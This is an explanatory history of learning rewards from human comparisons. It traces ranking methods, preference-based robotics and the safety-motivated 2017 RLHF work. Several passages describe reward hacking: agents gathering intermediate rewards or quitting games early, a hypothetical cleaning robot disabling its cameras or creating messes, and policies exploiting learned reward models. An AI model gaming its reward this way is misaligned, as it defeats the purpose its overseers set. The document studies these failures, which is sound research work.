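# Learning rewards from human comparisons: what the safety motivation changed

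## What is being compared, and what would count as a new idea?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a score that a programmer wrote beforehand. A person compares two samples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A statistical model turns many such choices into a numerical score, and the system then learns to behave in ways that score well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the method's flaws. By then, RLHF had become the central method for adjusting large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

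The method's best-known early demonstration is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind. They trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games from people's choices between short video clips, and gave concerns about AI safety as one reason for doing so. But robotics researchers had been training agents on comparisons since 2011, and psychologists had been turning comparisons into measurements since the 1920s. How much of the 2017 system and the work that followed it was new, and did concerns about safety contribute to the new part?

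### Rewards, policies and goals that resist being written down

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment (the angles of a robot's joints, say, or the picture on a game screen), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, which is its only information about what its task is. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, and is now usually a neural network. A trajectory is a record of the states and actions, and a clip is a short piece of a trajectory. Training changes the policy to increase the expected total reward over a trajectory, often with later rewards counting for a little less.

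This works well where the goal already exists as code. An arcade game computes a score, which can serve as the reward function; a goal of this kind is a programmatic objective. Most things people want done are harder to express in code. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, and ask what function of its sensor readings would capture success. A programmer might settle for rewarding the share of the tabletop that a camera sees as bare wood, but the robot could then get the maximum reward by sweeping the dishes onto the floor.

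The robot is hypothetical, but real agents have behaved in similar ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that gathered intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the agent finds behaviour that satisfies the rule but defeats its purpose. The problem is worse when rewards are rare. An agent rewarded only for finishing a long task may never happen to earn a reward, so designers add smaller rewards for things that usually accompany success. The agent can then satisfy each of these added rules in the wrong way too.

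A person could instead show the agent what to do, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from such demonstrations. But this requires someone who can perform the task, and nobody can demonstrate how to move a body that has a dozen joints and looks nothing like a human one. Or a person could watch the agent and give every reward themselves. Christiano and colleagues rejected this as too expensive, since the systems they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The remaining option is to have people judge a small sample of the behaviour, fit a function to their judgements, and use that function, called the reward model, to supply all the other rewards.

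### Why ask for a comparison and not a score?

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed in 1927 that people tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they put an absolute value on one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, trace a tradition of educational measurement back to this observation. Raters who give marks out of ten need a private sense of what a six is, which they don't need if they only have to say which of two things is better. That sense differs between people, and *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports that scales can vary substantially even after careful training, and even when the same participant repeats the experiment on another day.

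Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The researchers randomly split the 100 participants in each task into those who typed in numbers and those who saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger or better one. They then turned the numbers into orderings and counted mistakes. The people who compared made fewer mistakes in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for comparing and 46% for scoring, and for the areas of circles it was 6% and 18%. The gap was small for advertising taglines, at 29% and 31%, though "error" there could only mean disagreement between raters. Comparing was also faster in every task, probably in part because a pair needs one answer when compared and two when scored.

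Shah and colleagues' data suggest that people compare two items in some way other than scoring each one in their heads and subtracting, and that this way is less noisy. An argument that this result should be impossible assumes that people do subtract scores. It holds that anyone with two scores can work out which is higher, so scores seem to contain everything that a comparison contains and more.

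In later studies, experts also did better when comparing items than when scoring them. Yang and colleagues had practising lawyers judge legal documents that a language model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. The lawyers' comparisons recovered the intended order far better than their marks against a detailed rubric did (an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150, where 1 is a perfect match), and took less than half the time. The size of that gap may depend on the particular rubrics and on the artificial way of producing good and bad documents. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both compare and rate the same Chinese paintings. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, the experts reached 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. This smaller gain may be more typical.

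Translation doesn't fit this view well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports that raters agreed more when they marked translations on a five-point scale than when they chose between two (0.51 against 0.39 on a standard measure of agreement), after the least reliable judgements in each condition were filtered out. Raters in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found choosing only slightly easier than marking, 5.69 against 4.8 on a scale where 10 is very easy. They had trouble choosing when the two translations were similar, or similarly bad. In a test with only eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing was not significantly faster than rating, although the participants found it more natural.

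Comparisons also carry less information. One comparison gives a yes or no, while a score out of a hundred can take a hundred values. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that the usefulness of comparisons also depends heavily on which items are paired. Comparing the two worst candidates in a pool, however carefully, does little to identify the best. Shah and colleagues showed in a simple statistical model that the error of the final estimates shrinks with the number of judgements at the same rate under both methods, so the choice depends on how noisy a single judgement of each kind is. They advise trying both on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. Christiano and colleagues said they chose comparisons mainly for ease and consistency. Later evidence suggests this was a sensible choice for video clips of robots, but the same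 reasoning does not hold for every kind of human judgement.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward function has to output numbers, and raters who compare supply only choices. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 (the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied the model in the 1920s). Suppose that behaviours A and B have hidden scores R_A and R_B. Then

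P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the probability that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so a rater should pick A about 73 times in a hundred. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Chess Elo ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings determining the predicted chance that one beats the other.

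Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 0.73. This means that no number of comparisons can show whether A and B are both very good or both very bad. Zhao and colleagues had this problem with paintings, and used ratings on which the experts closely agreed to place the ranking on a fixed scale. The ambiguity usually does little harm when training an agent, because adding the same constant to every behaviour's score doesn't change which behaviour is best.

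The formula can also be used to estimate scores from choices. Suppose raters compare A and B 100 times and choose A 73 times. Each possible gap between the two scores gives this record some probability. A gap of 0 makes each vote a coin toss, which fits the record badly, and a gap of 5 fits much worse because it makes each of the 27 votes for B very unlikely. The record is most probable at a gap of about 0.99, so that is the estimate. This method is called maximum likelihood. Gaps also add, so if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A should beat C with probability 0.88, even if no rater compared A with C.

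An agent in training produces far too many clips for anyone to watch each pair 100 times. Instead of a list of scores, researchers therefore use a function with adjustable parameters, typically a neural network, that takes in a clip and outputs a score. Usually the network scores each step, and the clip's score is the sum. For every comparison, researchers compute the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's choice and take its negative logarithm as a penalty. If clip A scores 1.2 and clip B scores 0.2, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. Researchers then adjust the parameters to make the total penalty over all comparisons as small as they can, which amounts to making the observed choices as likely as possible.

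Because the function works from the content of a clip, it can also score clips that no person has judged. The method relies on this, and it is also where the method is most vulnerable. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers fit the reward model to predict choices but then use it to train a policy, and that success at the first does not guarantee success at the second. If training pushes the policy towards behaviour unlike anything the raters saw, the model's score can rise while the true quality falls. This is called overoptimisation.

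### Three bodies of work and three differences

The oldest of the three literatures is ranking, which runs from Thurstone in 1927 through Bradley and Terry to the crowdsourcing studies of the 2010s. Estimating the score of a tagline or a chess player's record does not change it, and the work is finished when the order is right.

Preference-based reinforcement learning, much of it in robotics, uses preferences to train an agent. Kaufmann et al. date it to 2011, when Akrour et al. and Cheng et al. introduced it independently.

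The safety-motivated line starts with the 2017 paper and continues into the training of language models. Terminology doesn't reliably separate this line from earlier work, because Christiano and colleagues used the older term, preference-based reinforcement learning, and the name RLHF came into use only around 2021. They wrote that others had considered the approach before, and described their "key contribution" as an increase in scale. Authors can overstate or understate their own work, but anyone who credits the 2017 paper with more than Christiano and colleagues claimed needs to explain why.

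Three differences look like the best candidates for new ideas. The first is the choice of tasks. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a goal for which they had no programmed objective, although one can learn a great deal about an algorithm from tasks with a known reward function to check against. The second is the source of the judgements. Hired contractors, given a sentence or two of instruction, answered questions while the agent continued training without waiting for them. The third is the attention to overoptimisation, meaning the effort to find and counter the ways a policy exploits weaknesses in a reward model.

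### Four possible verdicts

Disputes over who invented RLHF often arise because people mean different things by "new." Each difference can be judged in one of four ways, and a made-up example shows how these judgments differ. In an imaginary town, coffee roasters have always set their blends by a master taster's scores.

One roaster stops using marks. She serves customers two cups, asks which they prefer, and calculates a score for each blend from the answers. If nobody had derived scores from choices before, this is a new idea, meaning a mechanism or question that earlier work did not contain and that nobody could have reached by combining or enlarging its parts.

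Years later, the two-cup test and machines that adjust blends automatically are both common, but in separate shops. A second roaster connects them so that customers' choices steer the machine. Only the combination is new. This can still be an achievement, since parts that work alone may fail together.

Then a chain of cafés copies the arrangement with 40,000 customers instead of the second roaster's 40, which is new scale. Growth can also force people to invent things. If the chain has to devise a way to spot customers who pick cups at random, that method is a separate difference and should be judged separately.

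Finally, a competitor runs the same machine with the same 40 customers and advertises it as protection against blends that win prizes but taste foul. Only the framing is new. But if the advertisement leads him to look for such blends and build a test that catches them, the test is a further difference that resulted partly from the framing.

In this report, "earlier" work means work published before the 2017 paper, whether or not that paper's authors knew of it. The verdicts concern what was new in the field, so an idea they reinvented independently does not count as new.

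## What had ranking and robotics researchers built before 2017?

### Learning from clicks

Web search gave ranking researchers far more comparisons than any laboratory could. By the early 2000s several groups were trying to learn the order of search results from data, but few users would take the time to grade results. Clicks were very easy to collect, but a click is a poor measure of a result's quality, because people favour whatever the engine puts at the top. In 2002 Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, proposed treating clicks as comparisons. Suppose a user skips the first two results and clicks on the third. People mostly read a results page from top to bottom, so this user has probably seen all three and found the third more promising. The click therefore yields two comparisons, third over first and third over second, but doesn't show whether the third page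 was any good.

Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*, tested this reading of clicks. They recorded the searches of 16 people and had five judges rank the results. Comparisons inferred from clicks matched the judges' preferences 78.2% of the time. Chance would have given 50%, and two judges who looked at the same pages agreed 86.4% of the time, so clicks were not much worse than asking people. Radlinski and Joachims also inferred comparisons from failed searches. Someone who clicks on nothing, rewords the query and then clicks on a page would presumably have preferred that page to the top results of the first search. These comparisons matched the judges' preferences 84.5% of the time.

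Joachims's method for turning such comparisons into scores is the ranking support vector machine, or ranking SVM. (A support vector machine is an older technique that separates two groups of data points with the widest gap it can find.) A list of numbers, φ, describes how well a page fits a query: how many of the query's words appear in the title, for instance. The page's score is w·φ, which means multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the products. The task is to find the weights w. Every comparison in which a user preferred page i to page j adds a constraint:

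w·φ_i − w·φ_j ≥ 1 − ξ_ij, with ξ_ij ≥ 0

Among all possible weights, the method takes those that minimise

½‖w‖² + C × (the sum of all ξ_ij)

The preferred page's score should exceed the other's by at least 1, the margin. The slack ξ_ij is the amount by which this gap falls short, and the constant C sets how heavily shortfalls are penalized. The slack for one comparison is max(0, 1 − gap), known as the hinge loss. It is 0 for a lead of 5, 0.6 for a lead of 0.4, and 3 for a deficit of 2. If the margin were 0, setting every weight to zero would tie every pair and satisfy every constraint. The term ½‖w‖² penalizes large weights, which could otherwise grow until every tiny lead exceeded 1.

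Joachims's *Reliable Feedback from Clicking Behavior in Adaptive WWW Search* reports that a ranking SVM trained on only a few hundred queries from one focused group of users served that group better than Google did.

### RankNet and the 2017 loss

Three years after the ranking SVM, a team at Microsoft replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. Their system, RankNet, which Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, tested on data from a commercial search engine, passes two pages through the same network to get two scores, s_i and s_j. It converts the gap into a probability, P, with the Bradley-Terry formula and charges a penalty for each pair:

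loss = −t × log P − (1 − t) × log(1 − P)

Here t is 1 if page i should rank higher, 0 if page j should, and 0.5 for a tie.

Christiano and colleagues gave the probability that a rater prefers clip A to clip B as exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)), where R_A and R_B are the clips' summed rewards. Dividing top and bottom by exp(R_A) gives the Bradley-Terry formula, which RankNet had already applied to pages. The loss is also the same, including the value of 0.5 for a tie, apart from a small allowance for raters who answer at random. Christiano and colleagues credited the formula to Bradley and Terry. Training a neural network's scores on pairs with this loss was not a new idea, since RankNet had done it twelve years earlier.

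The hinge loss and the logistic loss (the usual name for RankNet's) are similar on a single comparison but behave differently when raters disagree. When the model has a pair backwards by 3, the hinge loss is 4 and the logistic loss is 3.05. When the model has the pair right by 3, they are 0 and 0.05. Now suppose raters choose A over B in 60 votes out of 100, and set aside the term that keeps weights small. If g is A's score minus B's, the hinge loss for g between −1 and 1 adds up to 60(1 − g) + 40(1 + g), or 100 − 20g. This falls until g reaches 1 and the loss rises after that, so the best gap is 1. With 95 votes out of 100, the best gap is still 1. The logistic loss gives gaps of 0.41 and 2.94, which reflect how lopsided the votes were. This difference matters little with a single expert who never contradicts herself, which is how the first robotics researchers set up their problem.

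### One loop of preference-based policy learning

A robot, unlike a web page, can change its behaviour in response to its score. In 2011 Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag applied this feedback loop to small robots in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. They had swarms in mind, where a designer may recognise good collective behaviour without knowing what each robot should do.

The loop begins with an expert ranking two behaviours. The robot then demonstrates a new candidate policy, and the expert ranks its behaviour against the earlier ones. Software fits a function to all the rankings so far. Researchers in this field usually call it a utility function, and it serves as a reward model. The robot uses it to search for a better policy and demonstrates the result, and the loop repeats. In the 2011 experiments, the policy was a neural network with 121 weights that turned readings from eight infrared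 sensors into commands for two motors.

To fit the function, the software needs a numerical description of behaviour. The policy's own 121 weights are a poor one, because a tiny change in one weight can make a robot turn left instead of right at a wall, which changes everything it does afterwards. When Akrour and colleagues learned the utility from the weights, the robot did no better than with no utility function. So they logged every sensor and motor reading and had the robot sort similar readings into clusters as it went along. One cluster might hold all the moments when a wall was close on the left and both motors were running forward. A run is then described by a list, u, of the share of time the robot spent in each cluster. For a run with 60% of its time in the first cluster and 40% in the second, u is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, ...). The experiments produced fewer than 1,000 clusters, and if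 a later run discovers a new one, every earlier run gets a 0 for it.

The utility of a run is w·u, and for every pair in which the expert preferred run i to run j, the weights should satisfy

w·u_i − w·u_j ≥ 1 − ξ_ij, with ξ_ij ≥ 0

while minimising ½‖w‖² + C × (the sum of all ξ_ij). This is the ranking SVM with a robot's run in place of a web page. Nor is the match a coincidence, since Akrour and colleagues named learning-to-rank methods as an inspiration and did the fitting with SVMrank, Joachims's own software.

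The score w·u also closely matches the 2017 reward model. Because u lists the share of time the robot spent in each cluster, w·u is the average, over all steps of the run, of the weight of the cluster the robot was in. The weights are in effect a table of rewards with one entry per cluster. Christiano and colleagues used a neural network instead of a table, and a sum instead of an average. The sum gives the same ranking as the average when the clips have the same length.

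Christiano and colleagues described the earlier work as assuming a reward that is linear in hand-coded features. "Linear" is right, but "hand-coded" is unfair to these algorithms, because their clusters came from the robot's own log rather than from a designer. As the 2011 paper acknowledges, clustering has a severe limit because the number of clusters grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the readings can vary. The method could handle eight infrared sensors but would hardly have coped with the pixels of a game screen.

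To search for its next policy, the robot made seven random variations on its current best policy, ran each of them, kept the one with the highest utility and started again from there. In the maze experiment it did this ten times between one demonstration and the next, so it practised for about 70 runs for every run that the expert had to watch. Christiano and colleagues also wanted to save human effort by using a learned function in place of the person most of the time. A cluster that the robot had never visited had a weight of 0, so the utility gave it no reason to look for new clusters. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a bonus for runs that differed from everything in the archive, and raised the bonus after a success and lowered it after failures.

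The tests took place in a simulator rather than on real swarms, and the "expert" was a few lines of code that preferred whichever run came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. In the maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the same search ran directly on the expert's preferences without learning a utility function. For two robots that had to explore an arena together, the gain was about tenfold. In a toy problem on a four-by-four grid, however, a method that only looked for novelty found an optimal policy on about the 20th attempt, while the new algorithm took until about the 30th. Learning a utility function seems to help once the space of possible behaviour is too big to explore blindly.

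"39 demonstrations" also understates the expert's work. Ranking 39 runs against each other gives the software 741 ordered pairs to fit. A person could produce that ranking without making all 741 comparisons, since placing a new run in a sorted list of 38 takes at most six, but the total is still well above 39.

### How APRIL chose what to show next

In the follow-up, the expert compared each new run only with the best one so far and gave a single yes or no, so choosing the right run to show mattered more. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL* (active preference-learning based reinforcement learning), replaced the novelty bonus with a calculation of how useful the expert's answer would be.

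The 2011 method commits to one set of weights, although after a handful of rankings many different sets fit equally well. APRIL takes all of these into account. For a candidate run u_x and the best run so far, u_best, it computes the expected utility of selection:

EUS(u_x) = the average, over all w that fit the rankings so far, of max(w·u_x, w·u_best)

Suppose only two sets of weights still fit, both equally likely, and the best run so far scores 5 under each. Candidate X would score 5.5 under both. Candidate Y would score 9 under one and 1 under the other, an average of 5, which is no better than the current best. But the expert will look at Y, and the robot keeps its old best run if Y is bad. Showing Y therefore leads to a 9 half the time and a 5 the other half, an average of 7, while showing X leads to 5.5. APRIL shows Y because its formula gives higher scores to runs that might be excellent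 and would settle a real uncertainty, since a failed demonstration uses up only one comparison.

Averaging over every set of weights that fits is far too much computation with hundreds of clusters, so Akrour and colleagues approximated it. They solved the ranking SVM twice for each candidate run. One solution, w⁺, included an imaginary ranking in which the expert preferred the candidate, and the other, w⁻, included the opposite ranking. Each solution represents all the weights on its side of the question. To judge how likely each side was, they looked at the minimum that the SVM had reached, F. A high F means that the optimiser had to strain to satisfy the constraints, so only a few weights can be on that side, and 1/F serves as a rough stand-in for its probability. The candidate's value is then

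(1/F(w⁺)) × (w⁺·u_x) + (1/F(w⁻)) × (w⁻·u_best)

averaged over several runs of the policy, since chance can make the same policy behave differently each time. In an artificial test with between 10 and 100 dimensions, this shortcut came close to a brute-force estimate from 10,000 sampled sets of weights. It got worse as the number of dimensions grew, and picking at random caught up.

The tests on control problems used two standard simulations. In mountain car, a car starts in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to gain speed. In the cancer-treatment problem, the policy chooses a drug dose each month for a year. The drug shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and the patient may die. Akrour and colleagues again used a program as the expert. It preferred the car that reached the top sooner or got closer to it, and the patient with the lowest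 sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end of the year.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which started with a demonstration of good behaviour, found an optimal policy after about 7 rounds in mountain car and 2 in the cancer problem. APRIL had no demonstration and caught up after 15 rounds in both, or roughly 15 yes-or-no answers. A general-purpose optimiser never caught up within the number of rounds tested. The results are averages over 101 runs each, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

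Fifteen bits is very little information, but each problem had only two quantities to track and one control to set. The expert made no mistakes and was always consistent. The policies had 37 and 397 weights. The tests show that comparisons can convey a goal efficiently when the problem is small and the rater is perfect, but neither condition holds for a person watching video clips.

### Comparing single actions and short runs

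Comparing two whole runs does not reveal which moment made the difference. Two algorithms published in 2012 addressed this problem by comparing smaller units.

*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, extended the 2011 work of Cheng et al. and compared actions within a single state. The algorithm samples a number of states and tries every available action in each, then follows the current policy until the episode ends. It compares the outcomes to produce preferences such as "in this state, a high dose is better than a low one". A neural network learns to predict these preferences in unsampled states. The new policy takes the action predicted to win the most comparisons, and the process repeats.

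So neural networks were already learning from preferences and improving a policy in 2012, but the network's output was a ranking of actions, with no reward function. Fürnkranz and colleagues chose this deliberately, because their framework allows two behaviours to be incomparable. A treatment that leaves a smaller tumour but causes more toxicity than another may be neither better, worse nor equally good. A single hidden score can't represent that, because any two numbers are either equal or in order. In their framework, one policy beats another if, whatever outcome is picked as a standard, it is at least as likely as the other to do as well as that standard. The 2017 system is less general in this respect because it uses a single score.

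The method required a huge number of comparisons. With four possible actions, there are six pairs to compare in every sampled state, and the comparisons must be repeated in every round. The method also requires returning the system to exactly the same state repeatedly, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible with a robot. The researchers could make so many comparisons because a program derived the preferences from the simulated outcomes.

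Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) asked an expert to compare short runs of two policies that started in the same state, which is quite close to the clips of 2017. But they used the answers to infer a target policy. They assumed that the expert has this policy in mind and tends to prefer the run closer to what it would have done. After each answer, they used Bayes' rule to update the probability that each policy was the target. To choose a question, the algorithm could look for two plausible policies that would produce very different runs, or for the pair whose answer should change these probabilities the most.

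The weak point is the measure of closeness between two runs. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that somebody has to define a meaningful distance, which in many domains takes a great deal of knowledge about the task. This isn't obviously easier than writing a reward function. The raters were also simulated, and according to Christiano and colleagues, their answers came from the same probability model that the algorithm then fitted. Good results under those conditions show that the calculation works, but not that people choose the way the model assumes.

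Starting both clips from the same state makes the comparison fair, but requiring this is also a limitation. If one clip shows a robot already running and the other shows it flat on its back, a rater may prefer the first for reasons unrelated to the policy. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could cope with different starting states. They overlooked the 2017 system from Christiano and colleagues, which the same survey included. The shared start was one restriction that system dropped, and its clips generally started in different states.

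### Ratings from people

The robotics systems described so far learned from simulated people. The earliest well-known system with real human trainers was TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. A person watches the agent live and, rather than comparing behaviors, presses a key to approve or disapprove of what it has just done. Since people react with a delay, the software spreads each signal over the last few actions. It then fits a model that predicts the trainer's approval of each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone tested it on Tetris and mountain car.

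TAMER already contains a step that the 2017 method relies on: a model fitted to human judgements supplies feedback that no human gave. But it leaves out most of reinforcement learning, because its agent can't accept a bad step now for the sake of a better one later. The agent considers only the predicted approval for its next action, on the assumption that the trainer has already thought about the consequences. This saves a lot of computation, but the trainer has to anticipate the effects of each action and watch the training as it happens.

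Daniel and colleagues (2014) reduced how much a person had to watch the robot. Their robot learned to grasp objects, and an expert gave numerical ratings to some of its attempts. They fitted these ratings with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the value of a new case from similar ones and reports how uncertain the prediction is. The robot asked for a rating only when it was likely to be informative, and otherwise relied on the predictions. Like APRIL, this was active learning, but with a physical robot and a human judge. A number contains more information than a plain preference, but Wirth and colleagues, in their survey, doubt that people can convey the extra information reliably. Shah and colleagues measured this trade-off with city distances and taglines.

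Researchers had used human comparisons to train a physical robot before 2017. Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) taught a robot arm with seven joints to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. The person receiving the bottle compared handovers and could also rate them from 1 to 10, and combining the two kinds of feedback worked better than using either alone. The policy's performance levelled off after 80 updates. According to the survey, it is unclear exactly how many preferences were used or how close the policy came to the best possible handover. The method also relied on a designer to reduce the motion to a small set of adjustable parameters, and it would probably have failed with a much larger set.

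### The closest ancestor

Of these systems, the one in Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann's *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is the most similar in structure to the 2017 algorithm. They wanted an algorithm that needed no simulator and no knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. In each round, the agent makes ten runs with its current policy, and the rater compares the run with the highest predicted utility to the best run so far. The software then refits the utility function, computes the reward of every step, and improves the policy with a standard reinforcement-learning update that also limits how far the new policy may move from the old one. The survey compares this limit to the one in trust region policy optimisation, which Christiano and colleagues used to train their simulated robots.

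The reward was linear, but in a flexible set of features. For small discrete problems, every state had its own weight. For continuous ones, Wirth and colleagues took up to 700 points that the agent had visited and described each new state by its nearness to them, so no designer had to choose the features. They scored the fit to each comparison with a mixture. If n is the number of comparisons so far and g the gap in predicted utility between the preferred run and the other one, the probability of the rater's choice is

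((n − 1)/n) × [1 if g > 0, otherwise 0] + (1/n) × 1 / (1 + exp(−m × g))

where m sets the steepness. The second term is the Bradley-Terry formula. It carries only one part in n of the weight, so that getting one more comparison right always counts for more than widening the gap on the others. With 20 comparisons that is 5%. The 2017 loss is what remains after dropping the first term and giving the second one all the weight.

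The tests covered a grid, balancing a bicycle, swinging up a pendulum, and the acrobot, a two-part pendulum that has to swing its tip above a certain height. The rater was again a program, and it gave two comparisons in the first round and one in each later round. After 15 rounds, the acrobot needed a median of about 211 steps to finish, compared with 385 for an earlier preference-based method under the same conditions. A random policy rarely finishes within 500 steps, and the rater can't prefer either run when neither finishes, so the researchers made sure that every trial had a usable comparison in its first three rounds. Short clips partly avoid this problem, because a rater can prefer a clip that shows progress even when neither agent succeeds.

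Wirth and colleagues also tested two refinements that earlier work had treated as important, and found little need for either. A simple linear program that took less than a tenth of a second to solve often did about as well as a Bayesian calculation that took 80 to 150 seconds. Random variation in the policy explored well enough without a formula like APRIL's for choosing the most informative run. Both findings come from small problems with an error-free rater, so they may not generalise, but they fit the design of the 2017 system, which also left exploration to a randomised policy and fitted its reward model by plain maximum likelihood.

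By 2016, researchers had published a per-step reward fitted to comparisons, the logistic formula, features that no designer chose, and the alternation between judging and training. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues single out the 2017 algorithm's use of a deep neural network as the reward function, which made it far more scalable and expressive but required many more comparisons. Several of them had built the earlier systems and so had some reason to stress continuity, but the formulas support their account. The table below also shows a gap in the earlier evidence, because no person judged anything in the systems closest to the 2017 algorithm. Where people did judge a robot or a game agent, they mostly gave ratings, or the designer had first reduced the task to a few numbers. Some researchers had also begun to crowdsource preferences about robot motion, though for planning problems with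 known dynamics.

| Method | What the judge compares | Learned function | Hand-coded features? | Who judged | Size of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking SVM (2002) | Two search results, through clicks | Linear score | Yes | Search users | A few hundred queries |
| RankNet (2005) | Pairs of search results | Neural network score | Yes | People who graded results | Data from a commercial search engine |
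| TAMER (2009) | Nothing; approves or disapproves of recent actions | Linear prediction of approval | Yes | People, live | Tetris, mountain car |
| Preference-based policy learning (2011) | Whole runs, each against all earlier ones | Linear utility | No, clusters of sensor readings | A program | Simulated robots with 8 sensors and 2 motors |
| APRIL (2012) | Whole runs, each against the best so far | Linear utility | No, clusters of sensor readings | A program | Two quantities to track, one control |
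| Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) | Actions in the same state | Neural network that ranks actions | No, a few state variables | A program | Small simulations, including cancer treatment |
| Wilson and colleagues (2012) | Short runs from the same state | Probabilities over policies | Yes, and a distance measure | A program | Four benchmark control problems |
| Daniel and colleagues (2014) | Nothing; rates selected attempts | Gaussian process | Yes | A human expert | Grasping with a physical robot |
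| Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) | Whole handovers, with optional marks | Gaussian process | Yes, a small set of policy parameters | The people who received the bottle | Physical robot arm with 7 joints |
| Wirth and colleagues (2016) | Whole runs, each against the best so far | Linear reward per step | No, nearness to visited states | A program | Four small control tasks, up to 700 features |

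## What was the safety motivation, and what did it ask of the method?

The robotics researchers learned rewards from preferences because rewards are hard to write. Christiano and his co-author Dario Amodei faced the same difficulty, but they also worried about what a capable agent would do with a badly written reward. They described this concern in print a year before the 2017 paper, and Christiano had been blogging about possible remedies even before that.

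### A cleaning robot and its reward

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five research problems concerning accidents, which they defined as unintended harmful behaviour. They avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines because they thought these led to speculative discussion. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot, which illustrates three of the problems when it knocks over a vase because going around it takes longer, tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or carries habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous. The other two problems concern the reward itself, which the robot may game and which may take too many resources to provide.

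A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can disable its vision, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. Amodei and colleagues called this reward hacking and traced it to several general causes. A robot never sees the whole office, so a reward based on its cameras measures the office's cleanliness only partially. A measure may also track the goal well until an agent starts to maximise it. A robot that cleans more normally uses more bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain. If the reward is itself a neural network, it may give absurdly high values to a few strange inputs, which the agent can then seek out. This last cause applies to every neural reward model, so learning the reward from people doesn't by itself remove the problem.

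Amodei and colleagues doubted that each hack was a single designer's error that a better reward would fix, because similar failures had turned up in unrelated systems. In one, a search algorithm meant to evolve a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby PC. They conceded that the problem might not arise in the simple systems of 2016, or that engineers could fix it as they went along. Their case for working on it early therefore rested on a forecast that agents and their environments would become more complex.

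Ideally the robot's reward would reflect how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office. Suppose an inspection takes two hours and the robot needs 10,000 practice runs. Inspecting every run would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Inspecting one run in a hundred would take a manageable 200 hours, but the robot would learn nothing from the other 9,900 runs unless something else supplied their rewards.

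Amodei and colleagues called this setting semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward only occasionally, but researchers judge it on everything it does. The agent might discover that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection, and later that visible dirt, which takes almost no effort to check, predicts it too. Or researchers could train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever nobody has given one. Amodei and colleagues cited an earlier study that had done a version of this with human feedback, and thought the approach might be "eminently feasible". They suggested trying it on Atari games with an agent that sees only a few of its rewards directly, whereas the Atari agents of 2017 saw none.

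### Christiano's posts

Amodei and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that this discussion drew heavily on an informal essay by one of them, Paul Christiano, from his AI control blog. "AI control" here meant, roughly, getting AI systems to do what their operators want. The blog had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

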